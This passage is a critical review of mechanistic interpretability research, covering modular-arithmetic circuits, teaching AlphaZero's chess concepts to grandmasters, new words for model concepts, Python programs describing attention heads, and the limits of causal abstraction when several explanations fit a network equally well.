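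X = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Y = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

score(c) = X cos(wc) + Y sin(wc)

Both versions contain ten sines and cosines, but the second is longer because it also mentions X and Y twice each. A compressor like LILO's would not introduce either name, because the program uses each quantity only once. But no line of the longer version has more than four terms, and a reader can forget a and b after working out X and Y.

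X and Y also closely match the activity of combinations of neurons that Nanda and colleagues found at each of the five frequencies, so a reader can check the description halfway through the computation. A name for an arbitrary part of the formula would shorten the lines just as well, but the reader might find nothing in the network to compare it with.

An intermediate step can also be too coarse. In the Pizza algorithm, the network's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of several hundred neurons, has to double the midpoint's angle. "It doubles the angle" is short and accurate, but it omits the midpoint's distance from the centre, so a reader would have no reason to expect errors for opposite numbers when only one circle is left. Zhong and colleagues had checked the layer's output on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but the description doesn't explain how the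 neurons do this.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a compact account of the neurons. One way to estimate the area under a curve is to cut it into thin rectangles and add up their areas. Each neuron contributes roughly one rectangle. Its incoming weights determine the angle φ at which it measures the curve's height, and the size of its weights determines the rectangle's width. With enough neurons, the sum approaches the exact area over a full turn:

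∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

ReLU, the neuron's fixed function, replaces negative numbers with zero. The left side contains half the angle of a + b, as the midpoint does, and the right side contains the whole angle. This explains the doubling without a list of inputs and outputs.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' total differed from the exact area by only 3% to 5%. But without running every input, they could use the account to prove only that the error was below a limit of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The account is shorter than a full list, but they could not efficiently show how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out, so it misses part of why the layer is so accurate.

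They also found a detail missing from the Pizza description. Although the network's main computation follows the Pizza steps, its final scores fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (R² = 0.98 compared with 0.86) because most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This response helps the right answer most when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. The main frequency accounts for over 96% of the variance in most neurons' input, but leaving out the rest removes the network's protection against its most predictable error.

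Whether such a detail belongs in the description depends on what the reader wants to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote another researcher's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A coarse description may be enough to steer a model roughly, but guaranteeing its behaviour requires a finer one.

### When familiar concepts do not fit

Researchers may struggle to find a good intermediate step because they are using the wrong concepts. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use nearly all frequencies instead of a handful, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this impression came from using a form of Fourier analysis suited to addition.

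Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For instance, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which leaves 17 after subtracting 113 twice. When the paper analysed a one-layer transformer in terms of discrete logarithms, only a few frequencies stood out, and the analysis showed that the network converts multiplication into addition. A reader who knows about discrete logarithms can reuse most of what they learned from the addition network.

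In this case, mathematicians already had the concept, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask what would happen if nobody did. A machine may have concepts that people lack but could learn with effort, and it may also have "alien concepts", which people could never understand. If alien concepts play an important part in a network's behaviour, no choice of level or vocabulary will produce a description that people can follow.

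Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture about intelligences that contain explanatory knowledge up to some level of complexity. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory; in the weak version, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either version is true. They think mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak version, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it.

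They compare the principle to the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps some intelligences can likewise explain any other intelligence of the same class. The comparison gives only limited support, because a person with unlimited time and paper could simulate any network from its weights without understanding it. The principle also does not yet specify which level of complexity it covers, so a defender could dismiss any network that researchers fail to understand as too complex to count.

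The arithmetic networks are better evidence for optimism, because people could understand their unfamiliar computations using concepts from school or university mathematics. But these networks are tiny and their tasks have exact definitions, yet Zhong and colleagues left most of their networks undescribed, and ARC's researchers could not fully explain one with 432 parameters. Someone may still find a good description, so these failures don't establish that the concepts are alien.

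Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks. Their example is move 37 in the second game of Go between the AI system AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues write that nobody has yet understood the general concept behind it. They also note that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, for reasons people can't yet reconstruct.

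### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn chess concepts that AlphaZero had developed without human games. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with inferior sequences it had considered. They then looked for a pattern of activations that was stronger along the preferred sequence:

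minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here v is the pattern, z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at matching points in the better and worse sequences, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in v. Keeping this sum small favours patterns with few nonzero entries, which again favours short descriptions.

Many of these patterns would have been useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another AI could learn. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept only concepts that activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce better than activations from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving under 2% of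 the original concepts.

Four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles, then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves, then tried again using what they had learned. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In one position, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The players' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans.

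This is encouraging evidence that experts can learn a concept that is new to them. But the study compared each player's earlier and later performance, so some of the improvement may have come from general practice with AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues did control for this with the AI student, which learned less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from examples of the concept.

The study also can't show that most of AlphaZero's concepts are learnable, because the first filter had removed nearly all of them for being hard to teach to another AI. Schut and colleagues observe that the remaining concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in unusual ways. Concepts with no such connection to human chess would be a harder test of Explanatory Optimism. The players also learned to choose moves, which is closest to simulatability. They could have improved without being able to say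 when a concept applies or why it works.

### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the concepts. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for such concepts, so that people can refer to them briefly and combine them with ordinary language. Chess players use "fork" and "pin" this way, so they don't have to describe the pieces every time. A useful word has to be at the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, and a word like "thing" conveys very little because it applies to almost everything.

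They also want new words because old ones are misleading. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept its own label, such as sentiment-M, to remind readers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. This would guard against the mistake readers made with DIRTY's label "cmp", but readers would still have to find out what sentiment-M means.

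To test the idea, they added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. They trained only the new word's numbers, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contained it. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

Two of the words conveyed human concepts to the model. One meant that an answer should have the requested length. Without it, none of Gemma's answers in the test had the required length, and with it, many did. The other meant that answers should be varied. Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 without the second word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number. With the word, its guesses varied much more.

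Only the third word went in the other direction. Gemma rated several of its own responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a word, good-M, to produce responses like those Gemma rated highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good-M", the response was effusive. When they asked for one that was "extremely not good-M", Gemma refused to give a recipe, although they had never trained it on the negated word. On average, Gemma rated the "extremely good-M" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good-M" responses 3.2.

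A person can learn from this that Gemma rates rich language highly and refusals low. This describes only Gemma's behaviour, because the word doesn't show how Gemma arrives at a rating. The numbers behind the word are as unreadable as any other weights, so a reader has to work out its meaning from examples, much as the grandmasters did.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words might convey the same concept as a new word, but they object that it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other words, as if people had to define a house whenever they mentioned one. But a new word slows readers down, as new concepts did in Lage and colleagues' experiments. A word like good-M is worth learning if people use it often and, having learned it, can predict which of two new responses Gemma will rate higher. The trial measured Gemma's ratings, so testing people's predictions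 would be a natural next experiment.

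## Readable programs that only partly match the network

The word good-M describes Gemma's preferences but none of its parts. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes the parts of language models one at a time, in ordinary Python. In MIPS, a program succeeded only if it was right on all the test data. Hayes and colleagues accept programs that are roughly right, so they can work with much larger networks, but the reader has to find out where each program is wrong.

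### Attention heads

The parts they describe are attention heads, several of which work side by side in each attention layer. For every token, a head gives a weight to each token it can see, and these weights add up to 1. The head then averages information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. For a text of n tokens, the weights form an n-by-n table called the attention matrix:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

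Each row of Q is a token's "query", a list of d numbers that the head computes from the token's activations. Each row of K is a token's "key", which the head computes in a similar way. The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each key, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1 in each row. In models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-2, each token gives weight only to itself and earlier tokens.

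Some attention heads have very simple patterns. In one head in GPT-2's first layer, nearly every token attends to itself. For example, in a sentence about a girl called Lily, the final full stop attends to itself with a weight of 0.968 and to an earlier exclamation mark with a weight of 0.022. "Each token attends to itself" is a good short description of this head, though it leaves out the small weight on the exclamation mark.

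### Writing and scoring the programs

Hayes and colleagues recorded the attention matrices of every head in four models as they processed TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They summarised each head's strongest weights as text and asked a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, to write a Python function that predicts the head's matrix from the sentence alone. They then showed the language model the sentences on which its function had done best and worst, and asked it to revise the function once. They kept whichever version scored higher on other sentences. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head, for about $150.

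The score is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the real matrix A with the program's matrix Â:

IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Suppose a program makes every token attend to the first one, and we test it on the sentence "Lily saw Tom". The weights are in the order Lily, saw, Tom:

| Token | Head's weights | Program's weights | Sum of smaller values | Sum of larger values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
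| Lily | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| saw | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Tom | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | | | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The IoU is 2.4 / 3.6, or about 0.67. Since each row adds up to 1, the score depends only on s, the share of its attention that the program puts in the right place:

IoU = s / (2 − s)

Here s is 0.8. The first row contributes a perfect match that no program could miss, because "Lily" can see only itself.

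A program can score highly and still miss the most interesting part of a head's behaviour. For example, a head might attend to the first token from 19 of the 20 tokens in a sentence, but attend from the verb to its subject. A program that always chooses the first token scores 19/21, or 0.90, yet misses the head's only grammatical behaviour. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many heads in their models attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else, and that grouping these heads together can mask large differences between them.

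The paper is inconsistent about how well the programs fit. The main text gives a mean IoU of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to describe. The appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, and describes Llama-3B's scores as "generally moderate" compared with GPT-2's. The differences are not explained. TinyLlama scores higher than GPT-2 in both places, but the claim that Llama-3B is easier to describe than either is doubtful. BERT, in which tokens can also attend to later tokens, had the worst fit of the four models. A substantial fraction of heads score below 60%.

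### Replacing heads with programs

A program with a high IoU might still miss what matters to the model. Hayes and colleagues tested this by running the models with the programs' attention matrices in place of the heads' own, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. The model's own weights still determine what information a head copies from the tokens it attends to, so the program describes only which tokens those are. The program also works from the text, while the head works from activations, so the program describes the head's attention behaviour without explaining how the queries and keys produce it.

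Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by as little as 16% on average across three models. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, and a 16% increase would raise it to 11.6. This test used TinyStories, which also supplied the examples for writing the programs. Replacing up to 30–40% of heads did little harm to performance on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning.

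These results need a comparison, because many heads are dispensable. When Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. Deleting the heads is a more informative comparison, because a wrong pattern can be worse than none, which makes the right programs look excellent. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion increased perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted.

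On the multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well with heads deleted as with heads replaced by programs, until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. The paper nevertheless concludes that the method almost completely captures the function of up to 30–40% of heads. The question results cannot support this for GPT-2, because the model answers about as well without those heads. Small losses would also be hard to detect, because each set had only 200 questions and an accuracy near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs capture something the models use.

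### Programs written for other heads

For almost every head, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. The program written for the head itself was best for only 6 of GPT-2's 144 heads and 1 of TinyLlama's 704. Choosing from the whole library raised the mean IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 for GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 for TinyLlama.

If a few general programs fit many heads, the descriptions can be short. Someone who has the library needs about 9.5 bits to identify the program for each TinyLlama head. But this reuse also means that the language model seldom found the best available description of the head it was studying. Much of the fit came from searching the library, and picking the best of several hundred candidates raises the score even when some of the fit is accidental. The paper compares the programs with single random patterns. A fairer comparison would also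 pick the best of several hundred random patterns for each head.

It matters for readers too, because a program's names and docstring describe the head Claude wrote it for. Hayes and colleagues sorted the programs into six categories by their docstrings, then used the categories to map the kinds of head in each layer. In GPT-2, programs that attend to the first token dominate the early layers, and programs about syntax are more common in the middle. This map depends on accurate docstrings, and the language model that documented LILO's library made several mistakes with much simpler functions. Hayes and colleagues also found that programs in different categories did not produce clearly different attention patterns in any of the three models they tried.

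The paper calls its programs "human-readable", but it reports no test with readers. Some programs may be short only because they can call spaCy, a language-processing library whose English parser is a trained model. A line that uses spaCy to find the subject of a verb is easy to read, but it doesn't show how a person or a network finds the subject.

A test with readers would also have to compare their predictions with what the head does. Someone who reads "attend to the first token" can apply the program correctly to "Lily saw Tom" and still be wrong about the head, which gives "Lily" only 60% of its attention at the last word.

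### Testing the steps inside a program

Replacing a head tests only the program's final output. If a program finds the subject of a sentence and then attends to it, the test doesn't show whether the model represents the subject anywhere. Causal abstraction is a theory of how a program's intermediate steps can correspond to a network's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

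Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task from psychology in which someone sees two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A program for the task has two intermediate variables:

same1 = (x1 == x2)

same2 = (x3 == x4)

answer = (same1 == same2)

For the input star, star, moon, moon, both variables are true and the answer is "yes". For star, star, moon, sun, same2 is false. If we run the program on the first input but give same2 its value from the second, the answer changes to "no". To perform the same intervention on a network, researchers run it on both inputs and copy the activations that supposedly store same2 from the second run into the first. The network passes if its answer also changes to "no". Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the program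 and the network give the same answer.

Researchers first need to know which activations to copy. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). They are equal only when x1 and x2 are, so together they store same1. In a network trained on the task, no group of neurons corresponded to same1 or same2 in this way, but the variables appeared after a rotation, which replaces the activations with mixtures of them. In general, researchers translate the activations h with a reversible function φ, swap part of the result, and translate back:

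z = φ(h), h′ = φ⁻¹(z′)

where z′ is z with one part copied from the other run. The choice of φ matters a great deal. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a program and a network can agree under corresponding interventions without this showing where in the network each variable is. Researchers have to specify separately which part of the network stands for which variable.

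### When the translation does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, almost any program for a task will match almost any network that performs it. They assumed that there are at most countably many inputs, that different inputs always produce different activations, that any layer's activations can be set to produce any possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the program's variables.

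Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations still contain the whole input. A sufficiently complicated φ can compute the program's variables from that input, even if the network never does. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can supply whatever activations make the network output the program's answer. The translation then performs the computation that the program attributes to the network, much as a lookup table can pass weak tests of a parameter decomposition.

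The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, which the model should complete with "Juana". Their program has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a neural network as φ, the program reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models with random weights. It also matched small trained models that cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes a network that performs the task.

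Restricting φ to rotations and similar linear functions helps. When Sutter and colleagues used a linear φ on the largest model they tested, which has 410 million parameters, the program's IIA roughly followed the model's actual performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. But some networks seem to store information in nonlinear ways, which a linear φ would miss. They call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complicated φ may be.

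Requiring the translation to be linear also gives only partial protection against false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear translations can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a variable in the program. In one task, the gender of the subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations, however, failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed a more flexible translation.

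Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that such a network implements the program. In their view, an implementation lets researchers control the network through the program's variables, however strange the translation. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A translation that doesn't reflect how the network works gives no reason to expect the same of the network.

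One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The program's IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in φ's training data. One practical test is therefore to fit the translation on one kind of input and measure IIA on another. Relying on this test means accepting that a high IIA on familiar inputs is weak evidence that the network works like the program.

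In an earlier dispute over a similar question, Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that swapping part of a network's activations can create an "interpretability illusion" by changing the output through a normally dormant pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method.

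*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead fish responding to social situations. In one experiment, a simple classifier used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. At every layer, it did much better than guessing. But compared with results from 100 randomised copies of BERT, its result was not statistically significant at any layer.

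### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A good match with one program does not rule out another. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR for two inputs, a and b. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including:

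(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly without the rest of the network. They found 85, with a total of 45,543 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logical operations, or about 536 per circuit on average. They then took two candidate formulas and looked for places in the network where the formulas' intermediate steps could be computed. Both formulas had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

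A reader who wants only to predict the output can use either formula. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation needs only to be useful for prediction or control. But someone who wants to change the network may need to know which formula is right. Suppose we also want the output to be true when both inputs are true. In the first formula, we can delete "and not (a and b)", which leaves "a or b". In the second, we can delete "and not b", which leaves "a or (b and not a)" and gives the same answers. These changes remove different steps, so we would need to know which step the network performs, and where.

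The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match formulas to neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four operations. These are toy networks, and nobody can search a language model this way. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to XOR.

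More varied interventions can eliminate some of the candidates. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that networks commonly contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the output. In such a network, the explanations may disagree because each describes a different part of what the network does.

### Whether to choose the shortest

An obvious way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to take the shortest. This works better if the length includes the translation:

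L(program) + L(φ) + L(errors)

Sutter and colleagues needed an eight-layer neural network as φ to get a nearly perfect match at every stage of the 410-million-parameter model's training. The program is only a few lines long, but the program and φ together are not a short explanation. Even a full rotation of the smallest GPT-2's 768 activations takes 294,528 numbers to specify, although locating one variable may require only a few directions. Researchers once debated a similar question, how complicated a classifier that reads information from activations should be, and some proposed using description length to decide. Sutter and colleagues write that the debate was never resolved.

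Counting the translation would penalise the most contrived matches, but it would not always leave a single best match. Each XOR formula contains four mentions of inputs. With "and", "or" and "not" as primitives, the first formula takes four operations and the second takes five. If "and not" is also a primitive, both take three. Whether the first formula is simpler therefore depends on the choice of primitives.

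Some ties for the shortest explanation remain in any reasonable language. If two identical neurons can each produce the output alone, the circuit with the first is as short as the circuit with the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such a case, where a symmetry swaps two minimal explanations, and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of an arbitrary one. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

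Researchers also mean different things by a minimal circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four definitions. The strictest requires that no faithful circuit be smaller. A search that removes parts until it can remove no more may satisfy a weaker definition and still miss the smallest circuit.

### How much mismatch to accept

MDL may also select a shorter program because it leaves out something true. Suppose verbs were rare enough in the data for the imaginary head that makes verbs attend to their subjects. MDL would then select a program that treats the verbs as errors. A reader who wants to know what the head contributes to grammar would need the longer program.

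Geiger and colleagues describe a case where the less accurate program might be better. Suppose a network compares pairs almost perfectly but treats one unequal pair as equal. A program with a special exception for that pair would match the network exactly. With a simpler program that omits the exception, we could say that the network has made a mistake, and we might predict its behaviour better if further training tends to correct the mistake. This argument depends on knowing that the mismatch is a mistake. When a program for an attention head has an IoU of 0.67 and an IIA-style test is applied only at its final step, the unmatched third may well be part of the head's function.

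The mismatch can also grow when the inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on balanced brackets and code completion, then simplified the models' internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on inputs like the training data, but less closely on inputs that required generalisation. In some cases the original model handled the new inputs and the simplified version failed. In others the simplified version did better, so a reader who relied on it would have expected the model to succeed where it failed.
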